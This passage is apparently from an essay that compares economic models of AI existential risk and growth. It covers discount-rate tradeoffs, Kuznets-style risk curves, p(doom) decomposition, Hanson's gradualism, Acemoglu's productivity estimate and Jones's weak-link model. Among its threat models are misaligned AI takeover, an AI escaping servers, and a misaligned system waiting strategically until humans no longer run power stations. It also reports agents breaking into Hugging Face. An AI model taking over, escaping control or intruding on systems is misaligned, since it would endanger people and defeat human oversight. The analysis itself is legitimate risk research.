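All of this concerns the use of AI more than its development. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, and a sector that doesn't use it is safe. Keeping AI out of hospitals protects patients from bad diagnoses but not from an AI that escapes from a company's servers. This is the model's weakest point as a guide to existential risk, and it means the model can't be used to settle whether companies should pause training. The model also doesn't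 work when growth exceeds the discount rate, because future benefits then add up to infinity, so it can't be applied to Jones's 10% growth unless people discount the future far more steeply.

Another doubtful assumption is that society learns about the danger just by waiting. In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans argued that if regulators learn about harms mostly by seeing AI in use, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and that the case for it is stronger when society can reverse course. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that learning through use could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans's argument works well for faulty products but is much weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. People can still learn from a near miss, though, as Gans did in 2026 from the Hugging Face incident.

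### Passing quickly through a dangerous period

Waiting looks worse to someone who thinks the world is already dangerous. Aschenbrenner argued this in a 2020 essay, three years before his reply to Cowen, and Cowen quoted the essay in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020). *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the argument more rigorously.

They start with state risk, their term for a yearly risk of existential catastrophe that depends only on the technology a society has. Nuclear weapons are an example, since they are dangerous whether or not science is advancing. The total risk then depends on how long society spends at each level of technology.

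Suppose, as a made-up example, that humanity faces a yearly risk of 0.1% until it develops technology that ends the danger, which takes 100 years at the normal speed. The total risk is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 4.9%. If technology stops advancing, the total risk reaches 63% after 1,000 years and keeps rising toward certainty.

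This argument needs the dangerous period to end, and past technology has arguably made the world more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, for the same reason that a year of life is worth more to Jones's planner as consumption rises. Their planner chooses what fraction x of potential consumption people actually consume, and gives up the rest to reduce the risk:

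yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, α sets how much the risk rises as technology advances, and β sets how much a sacrifice, meaning a lower x, reduces it. In the simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming as before, x falls by half. Doubling A doubles the risk and halving x divides it by four, so the risk falls by half overall.

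A poor society in the model consumes everything and lets the risk rise. Once it is rich enough, it pays for safety and the risk falls. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Faster growth makes the risk start falling sooner. If risk aversion (γ) is above 1, the risk eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. With log utility, it falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain.

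The simulation uses γ = 1.5, growth of 2% and a yearly risk of 0.1% today. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so even a modest extra danger from moving that fast would outweigh the gain.

Governments are unlikely to behave like this planner. In the long run, the simulated society lets consumption grow by only 0.8% a year while technology grows by 2%, and gives up the difference for safety. Nothing in the history of asteroid defence suggests that governments would do that. The planner also makes no sacrifices until the risk peaks. The paper calls this unappealing and attributes it to the formula, in which the first dollar spent on safety has only a limited effect, as in Jones's full model.

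A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. If so, wealth alone won't reduce the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

They also assume that all technology speeds up together. If AI speeds up while defences against it improve at their old pace, the total risk can rise, and the paper includes an example in which the chance of survival falls to zero. Their argument is therefore compatible with a slowdown aimed only at AI, as long as it slows other progress little. It is also compatible with strict regulation, since one of the main benefits of growth in the model is that it brings such regulation sooner.

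### When speed itself is dangerous

State risk leaves out the danger of developing something new. An AI company that releases a model every three months has less time to test each one than a company that takes a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call danger of this kind transition risk, and represent the effect of speed with an exponent, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ and halves the time that society is exposed to it. In the made-up example above, where the total risk is 9.5% at normal speed, doubling the speed has these effects:

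| ζ | Yearly risk at double speed | Total risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 18% |

The conclusion reverses when ζ exceeds 1. When ζ is exactly 1, as Jones assumes, each new technology is equally dangerous however quickly the next one follows. If ζ is above zero and there is no state risk, stopping altogether is safest.

The threshold can rise above 1 if policy responds well. With the simulation's values of γ and β, once the planner has begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk unless ζ is above 5. But this result depends on safety measures that cover many dangerous experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. Measures that every laboratory must buy for itself don't become cheaper when experiments happen together. Testing AI models is probably a mix of the two, since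 companies can share methods but must test each model separately.

In practice both kinds of risk exist. Suppose that half of the 0.1% yearly risk in the example comes from weapons the world already has, and the other half comes from new development and rises with the square of its speed. Then the normal speed is the safest, and doubling or halving it raises the total risk from 9.5% to about 12%. If three-quarters of the yearly risk comes from new development, the safest speed is 58% of normal.

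The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Cowen posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025) with the comment "Self-recommending". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), transition risk can cap the safest growth rate, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI is advancing too slowly, or rule out that it is advancing too fast.

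The argument is also about whether a catastrophe ever happens, while people who give a P(doom) often mean this century. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that racing ahead makes sense if the peak risk is very high, as it might be with AGI. Suppose that developing AGI carries a 30% risk of extinction within 20 years and makes humanity safe afterwards, while staying at today's level of technology carries a 0.1% risk each year. The risk from staying put is 9.5% over the next century, but it eventually approaches 100%. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today should therefore prefer to stay put, but developing AGI is better for the distant future unless waiting would make it safer.

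### Growth that requires handing over control

Growiec and Prettner assume that AI itself brings both the growth and the danger. In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, they argue that growth can't explode while people still make the important decisions, because people are too slow. Only an AI that takes over those decisions can bring growth of 20% to 30% a year, and they expect such a takeover to be irreversible. They describe the possible futures with four probabilities:

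- p₁, that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives
- p₂, that it then takes over
- p₃, that it is misaligned from the start
- p₄, that it starts out aligned but nobody can correct its goals when that becomes necessary

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

Here doom means extinction or permanent loss of control. If every probability in the model is 50%, the chance of doom is 19%. Growiec and Prettner call this case radically agnostic, echoing Cowen's phrase from 2023. But the 19% depends on how they divided up the possible futures. If every route to doom required one more condition with a 50% chance, the figure would fall to about 9%.

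They describe several ways a takeover could go wrong even if the AI isn't hostile. Its goal may leave people out, omit something they need, such as fresh water, or include something that kills them. The side effects of growth may build up after its goals have become fixed. Or the AI may stop working when people no longer know how to run the economy without it.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner would accept for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The planner accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk keeps rising with consumption, the planner never builds the AI.

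The limit of 0.28% is surprisingly low, since Jones's earlier model gives limits of several percent for slower growth. This seems to be because of the value Growiec and Prettner place on life. Their published limits fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. For an American who consumes $47,000 a year, that level would be $1 a year. People today would then be so close to the maximum possible utility that growth could add almost nothing. The table shows what this implies and how the limits change if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

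| Risk aversion (γ) | Published limit on immediate risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 | 8% |

With Jones's value and γ at 1.5, the planner would also accept certain extinction after about 63 years instead of 196. The paper's claim that such AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on an implausible value of life. Sixteen percent is still below the radically agnostic 19%, so someone who believes the 19% figure should refuse the gamble, but someone who puts the risk at 10% should take it.

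The paper gives little guidance on timing. Its planner can't wait for safety research to reduce the risk, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their framework can't be used to find the best growth rate. They do argue that people must solve alignment before a takeover, because there would be no second chance.

### What a delay has to achieve

A rough calculation can compare the benefit of delaying AI with the risk. Suppose that safe AI would end all other existential risks, and that those risks are 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. A ten-year delay then exposes humanity to about 1% more risk from other sources, so it improves the chance of survival if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. Growiec and Prettner think the other risks are much smaller. If they are 0.01% a year, the delay has to lower the risk from AI by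 only about a tenth of a percentage point.

This counts only the survival of humanity. People would also die during those ten years of diseases that AI might have cured, and in Jones's model those deaths weigh heavily against delay. But for someone who thinks AI carries a risk of 10% or more, a delay that removed even a tenth of that risk would usually pass the survival test. As with Houlden's pauses, this assumes that people use the extra time for safety research.

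The table compares what the models assume and what they advise.

| Model | Can society undo the harm? | Does society learn about the danger? | Where does the risk come from? | Faster or slower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Only in some sectors | Yes, as time passes, even without using AI | Harmful uses, which do more damage as AI improves | Slow adoption at first, then faster |
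| Gans (2024) | Sometimes | Yes, mostly by using AI | Harms that appear once AI is in use | Faster, especially if society can reverse course |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | No | No; wealth and policy bring safety | Dangerous technology that already exists, plus the speed of development in one version | Usually faster for technology as a whole, but ambiguous if speed adds to the risk |
| Growiec and Prettner | No | No | Misaligned AI that takes over, with extinction at once or later | Don't build it unless the risk is very low |

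## Do Robin Hanson and Daron Acemoglu still expect gradual change?

In 2026, Robin Hanson and Daron Acemoglu both still held versions of gradualism, the view that AI's abilities and effects will grow in many small steps, leaving time to correct mistakes. Both have argued that change will come slowly whatever anyone decides, but their versions otherwise have little in common. Hanson thinks AI will eventually transform the world through a long series of small innovations. Acemoglu forecasts only about ten years ahead and expects AI to add very little to productivity in that time.

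### Hanson's case for small steps

Hanson made his case for gradual change at length in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with a research group that studies how AI may develop. He began by arguing that innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that a few big advances account for a fairly small part of all progress. The best locomotives improved quite smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up little of the total gain. The most cited papers in every academic field likewise collect a modest share of all citations. A big idea also tends to need many small ones before it is useful, which makes progress even smoother.

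Hanson saw no reason to treat intelligence as an exception. He thought a mind was a large collection of tools, most of them useful for only a few tasks, so no single discovery could provide them all. He compared the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code that spends 90% of its time running 100 of them. Someone who understood those 100 lines would know what the program was doing most of the time but would still be far from able to rebuild it.

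Humans look like a counterexample to gradual change, since one kind of ape took over the planet. Hanson answered that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in watching, copying and communicating took our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate culture. This answer also supports his critics, because if modest changes in the brain could lead to an enormous change in power, small steps in AI research might do the same.

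The "foom" scenario requires one team to suddenly pull far ahead of the rest, which can't happen if progress comes in small pieces found by many teams. Things should also go wrong on a small scale first. Hanson's example was cars. Most crashes are local and kill few people, so people can study them and respond. Engineers do analyse failures that have never happened, for instance in nuclear plants, but they need a specific design, with specific pipes that might burst. He thought 100 people considering AI's dangers in the abstract was probably enough until such designs existed. He also feared that repeated false alarms would leave the public unwilling to listen when the danger was real.

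He put human-level AI at least a century away, and smooth progress also mattered to that estimate. Suppose the best guess is 200 years. If a single breakthrough could produce it in any year, the chance is 0.5% a year, or about 10% over the next two decades, which is enough to worry about now. If it needs thousands of small advances, it might arrive 10% sooner or later than expected, so the chance over the next two decades is close to zero.

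That reasoning works only if someone knows roughly how far AI still has to go, and later developments have weakened this part of the argument most. Hanson relied on experienced researchers, who in 2019 could list everything their programs still failed to do. He acknowledged that timelines would look very different to anyone who thought that "a machine learning system like we have now could basically do everything" if it were big enough. Since then, developers have built models that write software and answer legal questions, largely by training similar networks with more data and computing power. Those models may well contain a vast number of small, specific skills, as Hanson would expect. But he doubted that an easy learning algorithm could find such skills, and fairly general training methods have found many of them.

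Hanson also said he would change his mind if a better architecture made a system 10 or 100 times better than its rivals, not just 10% better. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, might qualify. But its inventors at Google published it in 2017 and others copied it, so even this advance did not let one company take over the world. He also proposed watching a government database that rates how automated some 800 kinds of job are. Over the previous twenty years, the factors that predicted automation had hardly changed, and increases in a job's automation had almost no effect on its wages or employment.

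### What changed in Hanson's view

Hanson expects change to come in small steps, but he thinks growth may eventually become very fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a reader in Yudkowsky's camp, opens with his March 2023 forecast that the economy may eventually double every few months. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, far faster than the 10% growth in Jones's examples.

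The combination makes Hanson's advice to fix problems as they appear somewhat harder to follow. If a regulator in that future still took a year to investigate an accident and write a rule, the economy would be sixteen times as large by the time the rule was published. Hanson could reply that AI would speed up the investigators too. That may be true, but it assumes that the investigating AI is trustworthy.

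The writer Richard Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson told him, in an interview some time after mid-2022, that the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world was less than 1%. The figure covers only one route to catastrophe and has no date attached. It is also only an upper limit, so Hanson's estimate could be above or below 0.24%, the level at which Jones's full model starts to justify safety spending.

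Liron Shapira, who thinks catastrophe is likely, debated Hanson in 2024, hoping to produce the authoritative sequel to Hanson's 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. His commentary, *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, describes Hanson's position as many connected claims, often backed by studies. Shapira had rehearsed Hanson's side beforehand and still could not fully predict Hanson's answers. Such a position is hard to test because one failed prediction would not refute most of the other claims.

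In *Robin Hanson*, a 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Hanson still expected AIs to eventually become more capable than everyone else and run the world, much as farmers displaced foragers and industrial societies displaced farmers. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants, so this prospect alarms him less than it does most people. But he said that in the last few years he had come to "fear and maybe even expect" a longer wait for the future described in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. That book is about computer emulations of individual human brains, so his remark is not strictly a forecast about language models. He still saw a substantial chance that emulations would be the first human-level AI.

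Hanson still believed that AI would eventually dominate, but he became less confident that it would do so soon enough, while many other people began to expect it sooner. According to the programme's description of the interview, his greatest worry was humanity losing its ability to evolve culturally, and the topics included falling fertility.

In 2019, Hanson advised waiting for concrete systems and failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 meet both conditions, so his advice to wait no longer applies. Someone who accepted all of his reasoning in 2019 could therefore consistently favour far more safety work today.

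### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu's forecast comes from a short calculation. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is what an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He had circulated the paper in 2024, a few months before he won the Nobel Prize in economics. It relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If an activity makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. For AI, this becomes:

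productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving

Acemoglu took each number from research available at the time.

- About 20% of the work in the American economy is exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do it or help with it.
- Companies can profitably automate about 23% of that within ten years, so AI affects 4.6% of all work. This is the source of the "5%" that he still quotes.
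- AI cuts the cost of an affected task by about 14%. Early experiments with AI writing and customer-service tools suggested a saving of 27% in labour costs, and labour is a little over half of the total cost.

Multiplying 20% × 23% × 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and to mark as right or wrong, and he expected AI to save less on harder ones. GDP rises more than productivity because companies also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his range for the GDP increase as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

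Readers can easily mistake these for yearly figures, as Cowen warned in a Marginal Revolution post about the first draft, also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The draft's estimate was 0.71% for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. Cowen would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. His later forecast of an extra half point of growth a year makes the economy about 5% larger after ten years, roughly three times the effect Acemoglu expects.

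### Are the inputs out of date?

All three numbers describe early systems. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere estimated the 20% in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, whereas language models now do most of the office work in question. The cost savings come from people using early tools that suggested text, not agents that carry out whole tasks.

Exposure can also rise suddenly. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's method with newer studies, and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job at 49% contributes nothing, so a small improvement in the models can add an entire occupation to the calculation.

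The table shows how much the inputs matter. Only the first row uses Acemoglu's numbers, and the others are illustrations.

| Case | Work exposed | Share of that worth automating | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Wider use | 40% | 50% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Wider use, cost savings doubled | 40% | 50% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| Close to AGI | 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% |

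The third row comes to a little over half a percentage point a year, so Acemoglu's own formula can produce a figure close to Cowen's forecast. The last row is only a rough guide, because Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the channels that could matter most. The multiplication counts only cheaper ways of doing work that people already do. It excludes new products and faster scientific research, and better inputs would not fix that. The criticism is right about the method's limits, but new products take time to reach customers, so the omission matters less over ten years than it would over thirty.

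### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu has conceded that the technology moved faster than he expected. He told a Bloomberg podcast in March 2026 that agents in particular had advanced quickly, though they still fell short in reliability, judgement and understanding of the real world, according to Bug's *Nobelovac upozorava*. A month later, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Acemoglu rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that automation would be widespread within a few years.

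Acemoglu's main reason for doubting that agents will replace whole jobs is that a job consists of different tasks. He gave the example of an X-ray technician in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Digital Today and Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026) reported in May. AI could process some of the images, but the technician also takes medical histories, organises records and deals with colleagues. He called replacing such workers with agents a losing proposition for companies.

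In July 2026 he defended the forecast in an essay for The Humanist Review, a magazine published by Microsoft AI. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reported that he admitted in the essay that the 5% was "no more than a guesstimate". According to Inc. Russia, he again started with 20% of American work, this time as the share AI should be able to do by the end of the 2020s. He then estimated from the spread of electricity and computers that companies would automate about a quarter of that work within ten years. That is close to the 23% in his paper, but the earlier figure came from a study of what was profitable to automate. The essay's version is easier to defend, because old technologies spread slowly for reasons that better AI models won't necessarily remove.

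He also said he has used speech-recognition software since 1997, when he developed trouble with his hands. A recent version has a claimed accuracy of 99%, but a single error can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email. If one word in a hundred is wrong, a 200-word email contains two mistakes on average, and only about one such email in eight contains none. Automation saves much less work than the accuracy figure suggests if a person still has to check everything.

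Acemoglu's electricity example supports a slow start better than a small final effect. New York and London had central power stations by the early 1880s, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. Electricity's eventual effect on the economy was still large. His forecast also needs a fixed end date. Ten years from the paper's first draft end in 2034, but The Tribune's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*, published in October 2026, describes the same 5% as a forecast for the coming decade, which would run through 2036.

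### Capability and the economy since 2024

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Doubling every 89 days means growing about seventeenfold in a year. METR later corrected the recent values downwards by up to 20%, which doesn't change the general picture.

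The speed of recent AI progress counts against Hanson's century-long timeline, but less against his view that innovation comes in small, widely shared steps. Successive models have mostly extended a trend, and no company has kept a decisive advance to itself. Hanson was wrong to think that progress in small steps would also be slow. Acemoglu's forecast is less affected, because he can say that AI can do well on tests without saving companies money. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists evidence on both sides. It cites fast-growing AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough, but also AI's continuing struggle to run a business.

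The labour market has mostly behaved as Acemoglu expected. A Federal Reserve report from March 2026, which Infobae cites, found no general fall in job openings in industries that use a lot of AI, but warned that particular occupations might be suffering. Acemoglu also points to several studies in which most companies gained little productivity from AI.

National productivity statistics are a poor test of Acemoglu's forecast. If the 0.66% gain he forecast over ten years arrived evenly, the total after two years would be about 0.13%, too small to detect when American productivity normally grows by about 2% every year. The lack of a visible gain is consistent with his forecast, but equally with a boom that begins in 2028. A large, visible gain would count heavily against him, and the economist Alex Imas thinks one may have begun. In the March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*,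 Imas wrote that a big upward revision to the data was showing signs of gains from AI, though he did not regard it as the final word. In July, Acemoglu still maintained that the statistics did not show any effect from AI.

### A small effect is not a safety forecast

Acemoglu estimates what AI will add to output by the mid-2030s, and his formula doesn't account for whether AI could kill people. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that for truly huge productivity gains "we really, really need something close to AGI". He doubts that AGI is near, but if it came, his estimate would no longer apply. People who expect AGI by 2030 therefore disagree with him more about the technology than about the economics.

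Acemoglu does see dangers in AI. *Найбільший ризик ШІ*, published by Головне в Україні in 2025, reported that he told Bloomberg his main fear was "so-so automation", such as self-service checkouts, which eliminates jobs without making anyone much more productive. He said truly powerful AI would be a relief by comparison because it would raise living standards. That remark is about prosperity and does not address fears of extinction. But he also told Lichtenberg that the world needs global governance of AI, including shared safety regulations, and that the "AI race" must not get out of control. His model with Lensman starts from a 20% chance of disaster.

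Hanson expects a much larger change than Acemoglu does. He thinks AI will come to run the world, and the host of his interview with Info-Tech Research Group introduced him as someone who believes it will almost certainly replace humans as a species. But he doubts that a single system will suddenly take over, because he expects many firms and systems to advance together. Slow adoption by offices and hospitals doesn't confirm that expectation, since one AI could overtake all its rivals while most companies were still learning to use older models. Hanson would then be wrong about sudden takeovers, though Acemoglu might still have been right about productivity until that day.

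## Would slow economic change also mean low risk?

Hanson, Acemoglu and Cowen expect slow change, in Cowen's case because he thinks people and institutions will hold AI back. Jones largely agrees. In 2026 he and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, modelled why AI might take decades to raise growth. Within months Jones warned that the same features of the economy might bring some of AI's harms sooner.

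In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide production into tasks, each done by people or machines, and assume that the economy needs some of every task. The tasks that nobody can yet automate are "weak links", which limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. Jones also explains the idea in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which the NBER issued in January and the Journal of Economic Perspectives published in the summer. His main illustration, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, is the space shuttle Challenger, which blew up in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. Better engines would not have saved it.

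### Unlimited software

If a product takes 50 hours of work, one step after another, including one hour on software, an AI that writes the software instantly cuts the total to 49 hours. Output rises by 1/49, or about 2%, and no further improvement in software can shorten the other 49 hours. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and Jones told a Stanford reunion in May 2026 that infinite software would therefore make the country just 2% richer.

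The general formula is:

new GDP / old GDP = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to the unlimited tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The 2% result holds only when σ is 1/2, which also fits the 50-hour example. At σ = 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use in their simulations, unlimited software adds only 0.9%. At σ = 3/4 it adds 6%, and at σ = 1 or above it would make the country infinitely rich.

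Decent evidence supports a low σ. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour fall below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower still, because those estimates also include the gains from automating new tasks. They also point to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses spend on computing fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown.

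The formula gives larger gains when AI does more. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely on a computer earns perhaps half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. Unlimited output of all of it would raise GDP by 19% at σ = 0.3, by 50% at σ = 1/2 and by 238% at σ = 3/4. (Conversable Economist describes the 19% as the result of replacing half of all economic inputs, but replacing that much would add about 35%.)

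In these calculations, everyone AI replaces stays idle. If the displaced half of the workforce moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48% at σ = 0.3, a large boom by historical standards but far from explosive growth.

### Two simulated futures

In the full model, AI takes over more tasks over time, including research tasks. New ideas improve machines, better machines automate more work, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate two versions. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the pace seen in American business since 1950. In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. The table gives figures from their March 2026 draft, which they describe as preliminary.

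| | History continues | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly productivity growth of machines, minus that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person | 2% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high by 2040 |
| Explosion | Not for at least 75 years | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

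The fast version starts in 2020, so it already has the economy growing about twice as fast as it actually did. Jones has since revised it, and in his May slides growth reaches 13%, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates to 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

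Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If people must always do 5% of them, unlimited output of the other 95% makes the economy about 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow version, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth figures of the coming decades which one lies ahead.

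The underlying historical measurements are uncertain. Nobody records what share of tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points.

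### Breaking a link

Jones and Tonetti presented the model at Princeton in February. The summary in Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) concludes that explosive growth may come only after 75 years, so humanity "may have time" to deal with problems including existential risk. Many people find this inference from slow growth to safety natural.

In his own slides from that month, Jones advises using the intervening years to prepare. By May he had added a warning that "harms can come quickly!", citing Anthropic's Mythos model and the automation of software engineering as an example. The current abstract of his essay explains that damage to one link of a chain can be very costly, and that someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

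The model's own mathematics supports him. If software output changes to m times its present level, then

new GDP / old GDP = [(1 − s) + s × m^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With software at 2% of GDP, the results are lopsided:

| Software output | Change in GDP at σ = 1/2 | Change in GDP at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +2.0% | +0.9% |
| Doubled | +1.0% | +0.7% |
| Halved | −2.0% | −3.3% |
| Cut by 90% | −15% | −51% |
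| Cut by 99% | −66% | −95% |

A low σ makes the gains smaller and the losses larger. Anyone who relies on weak links to dismiss explosive growth therefore has to accept that the economy is fragile. In a real attack, firms would restore backups and improvise, so losses on this scale might last only days. A fall in output is also not extinction, although a long enough failure of food, water or power supplies would be an AI catastrophe.

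Attackers face weak links too. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to obtain materials, grow a virus and spread it, and an AI that only helps with the design leaves the other steps as hard as before. Hacking a lab that already holds the virus would skip some of those steps. Jones's warning is most convincing for cyberattacks, because nearly every step takes place in software. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses, but they have to protect every essential system, while an attacker can choose a single target.

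Fast growth requires AI to master nearly all the essential tasks, but serious danger can begin once AI masters one harmful task, which might happen decades earlier. Recent events fit that pattern. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Acemoglu maintained that productivity statistics showed no effect from AI. Weak growth is therefore poor evidence of low risk, at least for risks that come from misuse or from a few very strong abilities.

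This also worsens the gamble in Jones's earlier work, where growth and danger arrived together. At γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk in the 2023 model is about 0.9% for an immediate and permanent rise in growth from 2% to 2.5%. In the slow simulation, growth doesn't reach 2.5% until 2075, so the acceptable risk should be lower. Medical advances could justify a higher risk, and Conversable Economist suggests that better health may matter more than AI's effect on growth. But new treatments need clinical trials, which are also weak links.

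Slow change offers some protection. While people still run the power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose the machines it runs on, so a misaligned system that planned ahead would have reason to wait. Regulators also gain time to deal with harms that spread as businesses adopt AI. Neither protection helps much against a human attacker who doesn't care about the consequences.

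### Can AI research speed itself up?

The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI will automate AI research long before it automates nursing or construction. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether this would lead to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Even full automation of research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

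Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

- The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both roughly triple every year, which makes the return 1.
- They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in the formula.
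- The gain in research effort is the unknown. It has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. They concluded that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

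The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would then exceed it.

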